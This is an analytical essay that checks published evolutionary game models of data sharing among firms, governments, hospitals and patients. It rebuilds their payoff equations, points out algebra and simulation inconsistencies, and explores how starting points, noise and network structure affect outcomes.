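Free access can reward firms for withholding their own data. At a fee of zero, a firm whose partner shares earns 70 by sharing and 85 by withholding. It gets almost as much from the partner's data either way, but withholding saves it the cost of opening its own data and preserves their exclusive value. This incentive to withhold can grow as the partner's free data improve.

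Suppose the data were worth 110 instead of 70 to a firm that withholds, perhaps because it can use them against the partner that supplied them. At a fee of 50, the firm would earn 75 by withholding and 70 by sharing. Its partner would still share, because it would earn 20 by sharing and 5 by withholding. With Scenario III's other values, the government would have no reason to regulate. The state in which one firm shares and the other only takes would therefore be stable, although the paper's stability table lists this state as unstable under all conditions.

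A higher fee would end one-sided sharing, but a fee can be too high. The paper tests a fee of 150, which a firm that withholds its own data pays for data worth 70. A real firm would refuse to buy, so a lone sharer would receive no fee and still bear the cost of opening its data. Without regulation, it would again be stable for no firm to share. With the original values, a fee between 35 and 70 avoids both problems because it rewards a lone sharer while leaving its data worth buying. The paper's proposal that governments publish reasonable price ranges therefore makes sense, provided the range has a ceiling as well as a floor.

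Firms could also share data only with firms that contribute. A firm that withheld would then earn 5 instead of 85 when its partner shared, which removes the temptation to withhold without any fee. The arrangement would still be hard to start, because the first firm to contribute would bear the cost and receive nothing.

### Sharing the revenue from public data

Under China's authorised operation of public data, a government lets an operator process the data and sell the resulting products. *Revenue Distribution Behavior of the Authorized Operation of Public Data* describes several ways of dividing the proceeds. Guizhou requires operators to pay 20% of their benefits into a provincial development fund. In a Hangzhou medical pilot, operators return 40% to medical institutions as computing resources and data cleaning. Chengdu sends all net benefits to the city budget.

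Despite its title, the paper includes no revenue share in its payoff table. The operator receives the same revenue whether it protects the data or colludes with a buyer, so neither that revenue nor a share of it would affect the operator's choice.

The thresholds concern the buyer's access and the government's incentives. In the first set of values, lawful data are worth 300 to a buyer, and buying illegally saves 170. If the operator protects the data, a buyer who tries to cheat gets no data. The buyer then complies even without a fine or reward, because 300 exceeds 170. If the operator is corrupt, the buyer can get the data for a bribe of 80, which reduces the saving to 90. Under strict supervision, the buyer complies if the fine and reward together exceed 90, and here they total 120.

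In the second set of values, cheating saves 210 and the bribe is 100, so the buyer saves a net 110, while the fine and reward total only 80. Both lawful trade under relaxed supervision and collusion under strict supervision are now stable. The second state also requires the operator to gain from collusion, which it does because it nets 80 from the bribe after concealment costs and gives up only 60 in fines and rewards. The published condition counts the operator's reward twice, which raises the 60 to 84 and would make collusion wrongly appear unstable.

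The paper's robustness test is harder to reconcile with its payoffs. Four of the eight runs from different starting points end in states that are unstable under either set of values. In one of these states, buyers cheat even though operators protect the data, so the buyers pay and get nothing.

A revenue share would affect an operator's decision to collude if colluding lost it lawful revenue. Suppose that revenue were 90, a figure invented for illustration. With the first set of values, the operator gains 60 by colluding, which is a bribe of 80 minus the 20 it spends on concealment. Without strict supervision, it would protect the data only if it kept more than 60 of the 90, or two thirds. It would keep 72 after a 20% contribution, which is enough, but only 54 after a 40% contribution.

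Yet the institution that supplies the data may need a share as well. If releasing records cost a hospital 25, it would want at least 28% of the revenue, and only a share between 28% and 33% would satisfy both parties. The model cannot yield this range, because the hospital is not a player in it and the operator's revenue does not depend on the hospital's conduct.

### When users must consent

In *Platform Data Transaction and Government Regulation Under Users’ Personal Data Use Authorization* (2026), users supply the data. They decide whether to let a platform trade their personal data, such as individual details and browsing history, and the platform decides whether to trade. The platform can sell behavioural data, which describe groups of users, without consent, so a user's refusal removes only part of what it can sell.

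The paper concludes that consent promotes trading in two cases: when the price is low and behavioural data are valuable enough, or when the price is high and their value lies within a certain range. Let V₀ be the value of personal data and W that of behavioural data. Users receive a fraction α of the value, γ is the price coefficient for traded data, and D is the extra leakage loss that consent is expected to cause. If platforms trade, the published equations make users consent when

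α(1 + γ)V₀ + α(1 − γ)W > D.

When the price coefficient γ exceeds 1, more valuable behavioural data make users less willing to release their personal data. This happens because the equations multiply behavioural data by γ only when users refuse. Users who consent therefore lose the price premium on data that the platform could have sold without their consent.

Suppose α = 1/2, γ = 2, V₀ = 4 and D = 2. The published equations then imply that users refuse once W exceeds 8. If the price coefficient applied to behavioural data in both cases, W would drop out and users would consent whenever α(1 + γ)V₀ > D. The left side is 6, so they would consent however valuable the behavioural data were.

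Applying the price consistently also changes the platform's threshold. Consent then adds βγV₀ to the platform's income from trading, where β is the platform's fraction of the value, and raises its expected fine for leaks under strict regulation. If the added income exceeds the extra fine, consent always makes trading more attractive. It changes the platform's decision only when behavioural data are worth too little to trade on their own. The upper limit on behavioural data in the paper's high-price case therefore comes from applying the price inconsistently.

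Strict regulation has no direct effect on consent in this model because users gain the same trust from it whether they consent or refuse. A rule that protected only those who consented would give users a reason to consent.

### Reputation scores and automatic contracts

*A railway monitoring data sharing incentive scheme based on reputation value* describes a scheme intended to reward good conduct using a record of past behaviour. Two railway data centres, overseen by a regulator, exchange monitoring data honestly or dishonestly. A centre's score is the number of its honest exchanges divided by its total exchanges, with one honest and one dishonest exchange credited at the start. Five honest and two dishonest exchanges give a score of 0.71.

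If both centres are honest, each receives a bonus of kP₁, where k is twice its score. A dishonest centre makes an illegal gain N and spends a fraction a of it on concealment. Without strict regulation, honesty toward an honest partner pays when

kP₁ > (1 − a)N.

The value of the exchanged data does not appear in this condition because the payoff table gives honest and dishonest centres the same benefit from access. The bonus is therefore the only incentive to be honest. As in the open-data model, the regulator's payoff includes no cost for the bonus.

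Two of the paper's simulations give the centres identical values: k = 1, P₁ = 200, N = 50, a = 0.5 and a loss of 40 for an honest centre whose partner cheats. By being honest, a centre then gains 200 − 25 = 175 if its partner is honest and loses 40 + 25 = 65 if its partner cheats. Full honesty and full dishonesty are both stable, and without strict regulation the dividing line between them is 65/240, or about 27% honest. Yet the paper reports that the 20 random starts in one simulation end in dishonesty and the 20 in the other end in honesty. Strict regulation costs more than it brings in in both cases, so the regulator's payoffs do not explain the difference.

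The results on reputation are also puzzling. In one series of runs, centres with higher scores tend toward dishonesty and those with lower scores toward honesty. The payoff table implies the opposite, since a higher k raises only the payoff from honesty. The paper suggests that a good reputation makes cheating easier to conceal, but these runs keep the concealment fraction fixed at 0.6.

Each run also holds k fixed, so it leaves out the future cost of cheating, which is the main attraction of a reputation scheme. That cost shrinks as a centre's record grows. A newcomer's score rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after one honest exchange, or falls to 0.33 after a dishonest one. With P₁ at 200, this changes the next bonus by 133. For a centre with 80 honest and 20 dishonest exchanges, the difference is only about 4. Giving recent exchanges more weight would give established centres a stronger reason to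 stay honest.

The scheme pays bonuses and updates scores through a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. The contract can prevent a party from withholding an agreed payment, but it cannot verify whether a centre shared honestly. The regulator judges this outside the blockchain and enters the result. The contract also lets the regulator change the payment terms. If regulators tend to abandon rewards once compliance is high, the contract would need to lock the terms in advance and hold the money for the rewards.

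### What access is worth

Two models of government data put the value of access at the centre. In Xu and Qiu (2023), in *Open sharing of government data and enterprise decision making*, a local government supplies either basic or high-value data, and firms decide whether to use them. A firm's benefit is the value of the data multiplied by its conversion rate, s, much like α and V in the open-data model. When the government supplies high-value data, firms use them if

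sV₂ + T + Lₑ > Cₑ.

Here V₂ is the value of the data, T is the benefit of greater trust from the government, Lₑ is the loss a firm avoids by not leaving the data to competitors, and Cₑ is the cost of use. If V₂ is 20, Cₑ is 8, and T and Lₑ are 1 each, firms need a conversion rate above 30%. The government could lower that threshold without paying each user, either by improving the data or by reducing the cost of use, for example with common formats.

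The government supplies high-value data if the lower privacy risk and the extra benefit from firms' use together exceed the extra cost. If the lower risk alone does not cover that cost, and basic data are not worth using, two stable states can arise. In one, firms ignore the data because only basic data are available, and the government does not improve the data because firms are not using them.

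赵, 李 and colleagues (2025) reach a similar condition in *Value Creation of Public Data and Its Sharing Mechanism*. A firm actively uses high-quality data when the product of the data's quality, the firm's ability and the data's potential value exceeds the extra social value the firm must pass on. In their simpler model, the government opens data if the wider economic benefit covers its cost. They state in their first proposition that a larger benefit makes opening less likely, but their payoff equations imply the reverse, since the benefit appears only in the payoff from opening.

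赵 and colleagues also examine Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2020, using the dates on which provinces launched data platforms. They find that open data raised company value, and raised it more for companies that were better at using data and for those not owned by the state. The first difference fits the idea that access is worth more to a capable user, but they measure capability by sales relative to assets, which could reflect many strengths unrelated to data. Their printed regression also relates a platform's presence in one year to company value in the year *before*. Unless that is a misprint, the estimate cannot show that access created the value.

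## Checking a published stability analysis

A reader can find many of the errors described so far by subtracting one payoff from another. The checks below need only a paper's payoff table, its parameter values and a spreadsheet.

1. Rebuild each payoff difference from the payoff table. Subtract one option's payoff from the other's in every cell, weight the results by the other parties' shares, and compare the sum with the printed replicator equation.
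2. Compute every eigenvalue at every corner, using the numbers for each scenario.
3. If an eigenvalue is zero and none is positive, treat the corner as undecided and find out which party is indifferent.
4. Look for edges along which an indifferent party can rest anywhere, and for loops of corners in which some party always gains by moving on to the next.
5. Compare the signs of the payoff differences with what the paper reports from its simulations. A share can rise only while its payoff difference is positive.

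Some mistakes can be found without substituting any numbers. When the payoffs are fixed, a payoff difference can contain y, z or their product, but never y², because each cell's weight contains each share only once. One party's equation in Zhou, Wang and Tang (2022), *Evolutionary game analysis of environmental pollution control under the government regulation*, contains the factor y(1 − y)z, which includes a y² term that no table of fixed payoffs could produce. This factor is zero at every corner, so the two parameters it multiplies cannot affect that party's eigenvalues there.

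Another quick test is to differentiate a printed replicator equation and compare the result with the printed Jacobian. In *Multiparty Evolutionary Game Strategy for Green Technology Innovation Under Market Orientation*, one party's replicator equation contains the term π₁, but the Jacobian has −zπ₁ in its place, so at least one of them must be wrong.

### A model of shared medical tests

*A new paradigm for medical data circulation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the sharing of test results among Chinese hospitals. When hospitals do not recognise one another's results, patients have to repeat tests. The paper cites a Chinese study that put the rate of duplicate imaging examinations at 41.82%.

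Governments choose strong or weak regulation, hospitals share results or withhold them, and patients accept or resist sharing. Let x be the fraction of governments that regulate strongly, y the fraction of hospitals that share and z the fraction of patients who accept. Corners are written (x, y, z), so (0,1,1) means that all governments regulate weakly, all hospitals share and all patients accept. Guo and colleagues give values for three scenarios.

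| Term | Meaning | Pessimistic | Baseline | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | government's reputation gain from strong regulation when hospitals share | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| C<sub>g</sub> | cost of strong regulation | 33 | 23 | 15 |
| F<sub>g</sub> | government's income from fines when hospitals withhold | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| L<sub>g</sub> | government's loss when the policy fails | 20 | 15 | 10 |
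| S | subsidy to a hospital that shares | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| F | penalty on a hospital that withholds | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| B<sub>s</sub> + B<sub>n</sub> | hospital's direct and network benefits from sharing | 15 | 35 | 65 |
| C<sub>s</sub> | hospital's cost of sharing | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| L<sub>d</sub> | hospital's revenue from duplicate tests | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| B<sub>p</sub> + B<sub>t</sub> + P<sub>a</sub> | patient's benefits from sharing | 25 | 50 | 90 |
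| C<sub>p</sub> | patient's privacy cost | 40 | 23 | 11 |
| L<sub>p</sub> | patient's loss from duplicate tests | 30 | 30 | 45 |

### Rebuilding the government's equation

The government also receives social benefits B<sub>g</sub> and B<sub>ge</sub> from sharing. Its payoffs are as follows.

| Hospitals, patients | Strong regulation | Weak regulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| share, accept | B<sub>g</sub> + B<sub>ge</sub> + T − C<sub>g</sub> − S | B<sub>g</sub> + B<sub>ge</sub> | T − C<sub>g</sub> − S |
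| share, resist | B<sub>g</sub> + T − C<sub>g</sub> − S − L<sub>g</sub> | B<sub>g</sub> − L<sub>g</sub> | T − C<sub>g</sub> − S |
| withhold, either | F<sub>g</sub> − C<sub>g</sub> − L<sub>g</sub> | −L<sub>g</sub> | F<sub>g</sub> − C<sub>g</sub> |

Patients' choices do not affect the difference, so only y matters:

y(T − C<sub>g</sub> − S) + (1 − y)(F<sub>g</sub> − C<sub>g</sub>) = y(T − S − F<sub>g</sub>) + F<sub>g</sub> − C<sub>g</sub>.

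The published equation instead has

y(T − C<sub>g</sub> − S − L<sub>g</sub>) − C<sub>g</sub> + F<sub>g</sub>.

The two expected payoffs printed just before the incorrect expression match the table, so the mistake is in the subtraction. The second term is missing the factor 1 − y, so the cost of regulation counts twice when all hospitals share. The loss L<sub>g</sub> should also have cancelled, because the government bears it under both kinds of regulation.

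The published equations for hospitals and patients are correct. Their payoff differences are B<sub>s</sub> + B<sub>n</sub> − C<sub>s</sub> − L<sub>d</sub> + x(S + F) for hospitals and y(B<sub>p</sub> + B<sub>t</sub> + P<sub>a</sub> − C<sub>p</sub> + L<sub>p</sub>) for patients. With the scenario values, the differences become:

| Scenario | Government, rebuilt | Government, as printed | Hospitals | Patients |
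|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −21 − 12y | −21 − 53y | −40 + 25x | 15y |
| Baseline | −3 − 20y | −3 − 38y | 5 + 45x | 57y |
| Optimistic | 15 − 10y | 15 − 5y | 52 + 50x | 124y |

### Two conclusions that survive

In the baseline scenario, Guo and colleagues find that the system settles at (0,1,1), with sharing and weak regulation. The corrected equation gives the same result. Strong regulation always costs the government more than it brings in, while hospitals gain at least 5 by sharing even when nobody regulates them. The eigenvalues at (0,1,1) are −23, −5 and −57, although the printed equation gives −41 for the first.

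The optimistic scenario still ends at (1,1,1), but the government gains less from strong regulation than the printed equation implies. When everyone cooperates, its payoff is 115 under strong regulation and 110 under weak regulation, a gain of 5 rather than 10.

At full sharing, strong regulation persists only if the subsidy S is below 20, not 25, because the corrected difference is 20 − S and the printed one is 25 − S. With a subsidy of 22, the government would keep regulating according to the printed equation, but it would in fact gain 2 by stopping. Hospitals would continue to share, because they gain 52 from sharing without any regulation.

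The government keeps regulating in this scenario because its reputation gain of 35 exceeds the 30 it spends on regulation and the subsidy. Guo and colleagues instead attribute this to social benefits so large that the cost of regulation becomes negligible, but the government receives those benefits, which come to 110, under weak regulation too.

### The zero eigenvalue in the pessimistic scenario

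For the pessimistic scenario, the paper reports that the system has no stable equilibrium. The corrected eigenvalues are:

| Corner | Government | Hospitals | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) | −21 | −40 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | −33 | 40 | 15 |
| (0,1,1) | −33 | 40 | −15 |
| (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) | 21 | −15 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 33 | 15 | 15 |
| (1,1,1) | 33 | 15 | −15 |

Six corners have a positive eigenvalue and are unstable. The other two, (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), each have two negative eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue. Guo and colleagues note that the eigenvalue test is inconclusive in such a case, yet they label both corners unstable and then examine only the four corners where hospitals share.

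The zero arises because, while hospitals withhold data, patients get 50 whether they accept or resist sharing. This payoff is the basic benefit of care minus the loss from duplicate tests. Patients therefore have no reason to switch, and every point on the edge from (0,0,0) to (0,0,1) is a rest point.

The other two eigenvalues are −21 and −40 all along this edge, so if a few governments start regulating or a few hospitals start sharing, they soon stop and the system returns to the edge. It may return to a slightly different point, because some patients will have switched to accepting in the meantime.

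The corrected equations give these results for the paper's four starting points, in which all three shares are equal.

| Starting share | Regulation and sharing end at | Patient acceptance ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 58% |
| 80% | 0% | 91% |

From the 50% start, only about 3% of hospitals still share at time 0.1. Acceptance rises while some hospitals are sharing and then freezes.

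The paper says that the three shares in this scenario keep oscillating without converging, but also that all three approach zero. Neither description fits the equations. The payoff differences for governments and hospitals are negative at every point, so those shares can only fall. The difference for patients is never negative, so patient acceptance cannot fall.

Guo and colleagues justify testing only the corners by citing Ritzberger and Weibull, whose main result concerns the stability of whole faces, including edges like this one. Governments and hospitals lose by leaving the edge, and patients stay on it whatever they choose, so it is also what Balkenborg and Schlag (2007) call a strict equilibrium set in *On the evolutionary selection of sets of Nash equilibria*.

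A small change in payoffs would break the tie between patients' options. If consenting lowered a patient's payoff by 1 even when hospitals withheld, perhaps through worry or paperwork, the zero eigenvalue at (0,0,0) would become −1. Acceptance would then slowly decline, (0,0,0) would be stable, and all three shares would approach zero, as in one of the paper's descriptions.

### A cycle that a corner test would miss

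None of the three scenarios produces a cycle, but one appears if regulation costs 15 instead of the baseline 23 and sharing costs hospitals 25 instead of 15. Both values lie within the ranges that Guo and colleagues test, though they vary only one cost at a time.

The government's payoff difference is then 5 − 20y and the hospitals' is −5 + 45x. No corner is stable, and governments and hospitals follow an enforcement cycle like that in the inspection game. All patients end up accepting, while regulation averages about 11% and sharing 25% over each cycle. In this case, the algebra error in the government's printed equation would change the forecast, lowering average sharing to 17%.

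*Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) gives an idea of how often this happens by studying the kinds of resting points that arise when payoffs are drawn at random. A quarter of the two-party games where payoffs depend only on the other party's choice have a mixed resting point. By symmetry, half of those points are surrounded by closed cycles, so one in eight of these games has no stable corner.

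They also simulated a million three-population games. About 57% had exactly one stable state, 41% had more than one and 1.3% had none. These results are a rough guide at best for data-sharing models, because members of the same population could affect one another's payoffs in the simulated games, which makes stable mixtures possible.

### Simulations that contradict the equations

Guo and colleagues also vary individual parameters, starting with all three shares at 30%. Three of the reported results are impossible under their equations.

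| Scenario | Change | Reported result | What the equations imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | privacy cost rises from 10 to 40 | acceptance drops from 30% to near zero | acceptance cannot fall while the privacy cost is below 55 |
| Baseline | sharing cost rises from 5 to 35 | slower progress toward (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) is stable only if the sharing cost is below 20 |
| Optimistic | regulation cost rises from 10 to 40 | strong regulation remains stable | strong regulation persists only if its cost is below 20 |

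The misprint in the government's equation does not explain any of these. The first two thresholds do not depend on that equation, and the third is the same with or without the misprint. At full sharing, the corrected difference is 20 − C<sub>g</sub> and the printed one is 40 − 2C<sub>g</sub>, so both reach zero at C<sub>g</sub> = 20.

The simulations also ran long enough for the predicted declines to appear. Under the printed equations, if regulation cost 25 in the optimistic scenario, less than 1% of governments would still be regulating at time 1, when the paper's runs end. In the baseline with a sharing cost of 35, sharing would also have almost vanished by then. The simulations probably used equations or values that differ from the printed ones, and the code would show which.

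### What the errors mean for the policy advice

A recommendation can be sound even if the algebra behind it is wrong. Guo and colleagues recommend reducing hospitals' sharing costs, and the equations support this more strongly than the reported simulations do. In the baseline, raising the cost from 15 to above 20 would end sharing altogether, but they report only a delay.

In the pessimistic scenario, lowering the cost of sharing would not be enough to make hospitals share. Even if sharing cost nothing, a hospital would gain 15 from it but lose 25 in revenue from duplicate tests. Without regulation, hospitals will share only if that revenue also falls, which suggests that the fee-for-service payments criticised in the paper's introduction are an obstacle.

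Cheaper regulation alone would not get hospitals to share data either. At a regulation cost of 10, the lowest value tested, governments would end up regulating strongly because fines bring in 12. But the subsidy and penalty add up to 25, and hospitals need more than 40 to share.

For regions in this position, the paper recommends high subsidies and strict penalties, although its parameter analysis found the deadlock hard to break with these measures alone. This is because, in the model's equations, governments are worse off if they regulate, whatever hospitals do, so they stop regulating and the subsidies and penalties end.

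The recommendation makes more sense for a government that can commit to a policy. With the subsidy at 10 and the penalty raised from 15 to just above 30, hospitals would share as long as strong regulation lasted. The government would then get 12, compared with −20 when nobody shares. It could gain more in the short run by relaxing regulation, so it would need a statute or a fixed budget to hold it to the policy. Each patient would gain 15, but each hospital would lose 30 and would probably resist.

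The advice on privacy depends on a questionable assumption that hospitals receive the full benefits of sharing even if every patient refuses. Patients' choices therefore do not affect what hospitals do, and in all three scenarios patients already gain from accepting whenever hospitals share. In the pessimistic scenario, cutting the privacy cost from 40 to 10 would raise final acceptance from 58% to over 70% in the run starting at 50%, but hospitals would still end up withholding. If the benefits to hospitals were instead proportional to the share of patients who accept, the baseline run starting at 10% would end without sharing, while those starting at 30%, 50% and 80% would still reach it. Winning patients' trust early could therefore matter a great deal, because it could affect whether hospitals share, an effect the published model leaves out.

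Some of the paper's other claims aren't supported by its model. It says its simulations show that subsidies linked to performance work better than fixed ones, but the runs it describes use fixed amounts. It also says that network benefits grow exponentially over time, but its equations represent them with a constant, B<sub>n</sub>.

### Corrections and criticism

The medical model appears to have no published correction or comment, and Guo and colleagues appear to have published no reply. The same journal, *Frontiers in Public Health*, has corrected a similar paper. Wang, Qi and Cai's *Corrigendum* (2024) replaced several payoff equations in their three-party model of rumour control during health emergencies. The original had repeated the first party's payoffs in place of the second's and third's.

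They stated that the correction did not affect their conclusions. The algebra supports this, because the replicator equations they had already published follow from the corrected payoffs. In the medical model, the replicator equation is wrong, so a correction would also have to change the government's eigenvalues at the four corners where hospitals share. The discrepancies in the simulations would need a separate explanation.

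Critics of methods in the wider field mostly object to testing only the corners, where each population uses a single strategy. Song, Pan and He (2024), in *Study on the interior equilibrium point of a special class*, point to applied three-party models of carbon trading, supply chains and medical consortiums, and warn that this test alone may miss important results. They analyse games with a line of mixed equilibria. The eigenvalue along the line is zero, and the other two can be purely imaginary, in which case the populations circle nearby points without settling.

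*An evolutionary game theory analysis on the environmental impact*, which models the discharge of Fukushima's nuclear wastewater, considers only pure strategies and gives the usual justification, that evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs) in asymmetric games are pure. This approach finds every isolated stable point in models of this kind but misses edges and cycles. The label "ESS" can also mislead. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) notes that, under some definitions, a pure ESS may fail to attract the system if it belongs to a continuous set of resting points.

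Huttegger and Zollman object more broadly to what they call "equilibrium methodology" in biological game theory, the practice of building a model and then studying only its possible endpoints. They argue that this confuses whether an outcome is stable with whether a population would reach it. In work on the evolution of signalling, for example, an apparently satisfactory answer to the first question left the harder second one unnoticed. Similarly, finding that full sharing is stable in a data-sharing model leaves open whether a population that starts with little sharing would ever get there.

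## How the starting point, chance and small numbers change the result

Most published simulations start with half of each population cooperating. If a model has a single stable state and no cycles, this choice mainly affects how quickly the populations reach that state. If it has two stable states, a run from one starting point shows only which state the populations reach from there, not whether a policy would work from other starting points.

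In their parameter sweeps, Li and colleagues vary one or two values of their open-data model at a time, always start all three shares at one half, and record where the system ends. A regulator's income P is 3 in these sweeps and its cost C₃ is 5, so a regulator gains from regulating only when enough providers release good data and enough users take it.

The sweeps also fix C₁ = 6, V₂ = 1, R₁ = 2, L₁ = 5, L₂ = 7 and R₂ = 4. In one run, F is 1, the user's cost C₂ is 4, good data are worth 1.5 and users can extract 60% of the value. The payoff differences for providers, users and regulators are then

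A = 2z + 7y − 6, B = 2z + 9.3x − 3.4, C = 4xy − 2.

At (0,0,0), a provider loses 6 by switching alone, a user loses 3.4 and a regulator loses 2. At (1,1,1), the losses are 3, 7.9 and 2. Both corners are therefore stable, and at every setting in the sweeps, they are the only stable corners.

Li and colleagues report that the final share of users jumps between 0 and 1 as the values change, which they call a discontinuous phase transition. The jumps occur when the boundary between the two basins of attraction moves across the even starting point, and the stability of the two corners does not change.

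### Mapping the boundary

The run above ends with no sharing, as Li and colleagues also find. The share of users taking data first rises from 50% to about 79% at time 1.9. By then, only a third of providers release good data and 14% of regulators are active, and users start to leave too.

The same run ends in full sharing if 51% of users take data at the start instead of 50%. The next table gives the tipping point for other starting points, with half of regulators active in each case.

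| Providers releasing good data at the start | Users needed at the start for full sharing |
|---|---|
| 30% | between 70% and 75% |
| 50% | between 50% and 51% |
| 70% | between 25% and 30% |

Each payoff difference here rises with the other two shares, so raising any starting share can never turn success into failure. A modeller can therefore find each tipping point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Models without this property need a grid or a random sample of starting points. With 400 random starts, the estimated size of a basin is accurate to about 5 percentage points.

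A basin's size gives the probability of success only if every starting point is equally likely, but a country launching its first data portal probably starts with very little sharing.

Raising F lets more starting points lead to full sharing, but it cannot remove the no-sharing state, where nobody regulates. From the even start, raising F from 1 to 1.1 leads to full sharing. If only 10% of each population cooperates at first, an F of 40 is still too low to reach full sharing, but 50 is enough. The few active regulators are quitting, so the fines and rewards must change behaviour before they have all quit. F has no effect if no regulator is active at the start.

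### What temporary support can do

When both states are stable, support for sharing can be temporary. In the run from the even start, cutting the user's cost from 4 to 3 for the first 0.1 units of time is enough to reach full sharing. The cost can then return to 4, because full sharing is stable at that cost.

Support that starts later has to last longer. When the same cut begins at time 2, just after the share of users peaks, it fails if it lasts 0.4 units of time but works if it lasts 0.6. A government that waits for user numbers to fall before acting will therefore pay for more support than one that watches data quality and enforcement.

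This reasoning works only if full sharing is already a stable state. If it isn't, sharing breaks down once the support ends, however long it lasted.

### Random shocks

Dong, Liu and Mi (2023), in *How to Enhance Data Sharing in Digital Government Construction*, add random shocks to a model of sharing between government departments. Two departments each decide whether to share data actively, and a data management department decides whether to coordinate them diligently. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Stability of scientific big data sharing mechanism based on two-way principal-agent*, use the same approach for two research groups. Their equation for a population's share x has the form

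dx = xA dt + σ√(x(1 − x)) dω.

Here ω is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. In both papers the shocks are largest when a population is evenly split and vanish when everyone does the same thing.

Both papers also drop the factor 1 − x from the first term of the replicator equation. This factor slows growth as x approaches 1, and without it x can exceed 100% whenever sharing is advantageous. Dong and colleagues argue that the omission does not matter because the factor is never negative, but they overlook this effect.

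Both papers test only whether the state without sharing is stable. Zhang and Zhang's condition amounts to requiring that A be −1 or less. σ does not appear in it because the theorem they apply multiplies the noise by the curvature of a test function, and their condition is the one given by V = x, which has no curvature. The −1 comes from requiring the average share to shrink at a rate of at least 1, although any positive rate would be enough. Measuring payoffs in thousands of yuan instead of yuan could therefore make the same game fail the test.

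The shocks matter a great deal for where the system ends. Suppose the missing factor is restored, sharing always pays 1 more than withholding, and 20% of the population shares at first. Without shocks, everyone ends up sharing. With shocks, the probability of that outcome is

(1 − e^(−2Ax/σ²)) / (1 − e^(−2A/σ²)),

which is about 80% when σ is 0.5 and only 38% when σ is 1. Otherwise sharing dies out, even though it pays more throughout.

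Shocks that hit everyone's payoffs at once, such as a large data breach, need a different noise term, σx(1 − x) dω. The condition for no sharing to be stable then depends on the noise. When hardly anyone shares, A, the average extra payoff from sharing, must be less than σ²/2. If σ is 2, sharing will fade from a small beginning unless A is more than 2.

### Two stable states among government departments

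A companion article by Dong and Mi in 智能社会研究 (2023) gives the full payoffs of the interdepartmental model but leaves out the noise. If the same payoffs apply to the values in Dong and colleagues' simulations, that model also has two stable states. When nobody cooperates, either department would lose 17.5 by sharing alone, and the data management department would lose 9 by becoming diligent. When everyone cooperates, the two departments would lose 33.5 and 32 if they stopped sharing alone, and the data management department would lose 5 if it stopped being diligent.

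This agrees with the simulations, in which cooperation emerges from starts at 50% and 80% but not from 20%. Dong and colleagues then run all their tests of individual parameters from the 50% start. At that point the second department gains only about 0.1 by sharing, so the start is very close to the boundary, and without noise a start at 45% would end in no sharing. Near such a boundary, the fraction of many runs that end in sharing is much more informative than the result of a single noisy run.

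The companion article identifies two stable states in one of its four scenarios. In that scenario, with diligent coordination, the first department gains from sharing once the second shares more than 41% of the time, but the second gains only once the first shares more than 62% of the time. 智能社会研究 attributes the difference between sharing and not sharing largely to trust between agencies and to rewards from above.

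A cheaper remedy would be to change who pays the penalty for bad public reviews. In the payoff table, both departments pay it when one shares and the other withholds. If only the department that withholds had to pay, then with the values in Dong and colleagues' simulations, a department that shared alone would gain 5 instead of losing 17.5. The state in which neither department shares would no longer be stable, so the starting point would matter much less.

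### Small populations and copying errors

The replicator equation assumes very large populations. In a population of N members, a common alternative is to let one member at a time compare itself with another chosen at random. If the other earns g more, the member copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−sg)),

where s measures how strongly members respond to payoffs. Occasionally a member instead picks an option at random, which represents an error or an experiment.

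Suppose the selection strength s is 0.1 and a single regulator starts enforcing, at a loss of 2, in the no-sharing state of Li and colleagues' sweeps. With 10 regulators, the probability that all of them end up enforcing through chance copying is about 3.5%. With 50, it is about 1 in 100,000. Chance can therefore move a small group of regulators out of a bad state that would trap a large one.

Errors keep reintroducing abandoned options, so the system, unlike the finite inspection model of Ishikawa and Fontanari, never settles permanently. The important result is where it spends most of its time. If errors are rare and the three populations are large and equal in size, the system usually leaves a state by the route on which members lose least in total.

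When F is 1, one such route out of no sharing has a total loss of 3.4. Regulators start enforcing at a loss of 2, users take data at a loss of 1.4, and providers then gain by improving quality. The easiest route out of full sharing has a total loss of 3. Regulators stop enforcing at a loss of 2, providers let quality slip at a loss of 1, and users then gain by leaving. Because the second total is smaller, the system spends nearly all its time without sharing.

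If F rises above 1.2, the users' loss on the first route falls below 1 and the comparison reverses. Fines then determine the long-run outcome, even though the state with no sharing is still stable under the replicator equation.

### Who shares with whom

Random matching describes supply chains poorly because each firm deals with the same few partners, and this can affect the result. In the two-firm model with a compensation fee of 26 and no regulation, each firm earns 70 if both share and 5 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets −4 and its partner gets 59. With these payoffs, sharing spreads in a large, randomly matched population only if more than 45% of firms already share.

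In a ring of 100 firms, each firm trades with its two neighbours and adds up the two payoffs. In each round, every firm copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. If three adjacent firms share at the start, the sharer at either end earns 70 − 4 = 66. The withholder next to it earns 59 + 5 = 64, so it switches to sharing.

Sharing starts with 3 of the 100 firms and spreads by one firm in each direction per round, so 99 firms share after 48 rounds. The last firm then trades with two sharers, earns 118 and continues to withhold. In a mixed population, sharing would have died out from the same 3% start.

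If the three sharers were scattered around the ring instead, each would earn −8 and stop sharing after one round. A pilot programme with a limited budget might therefore do better to recruit three firms that trade with one another than three in different industries. Even then, if the fee is 24, the three adjacent firms keep sharing but no others join them.

### Other ways of learning

Firms may also respond to current conditions directly, without copying anyone. In the best-response rule, members reconsider at a constant rate and choose whichever option currently pays more:

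x' = b − x, where b is 1 if A is positive and 0 if A is negative.

The strict Nash equilibria remain stable when players choose best responses instead of copying others, but the range of starting points that leads to each one changes. In the run from Li and colleagues' sweeps, where half of providers and regulators cooperate at the start, full sharing requires more than 62% of users to take data at first, compared with about 51% under copying. A start with 60% of users taking data therefore leads to full sharing under copying but to no sharing under best responses.

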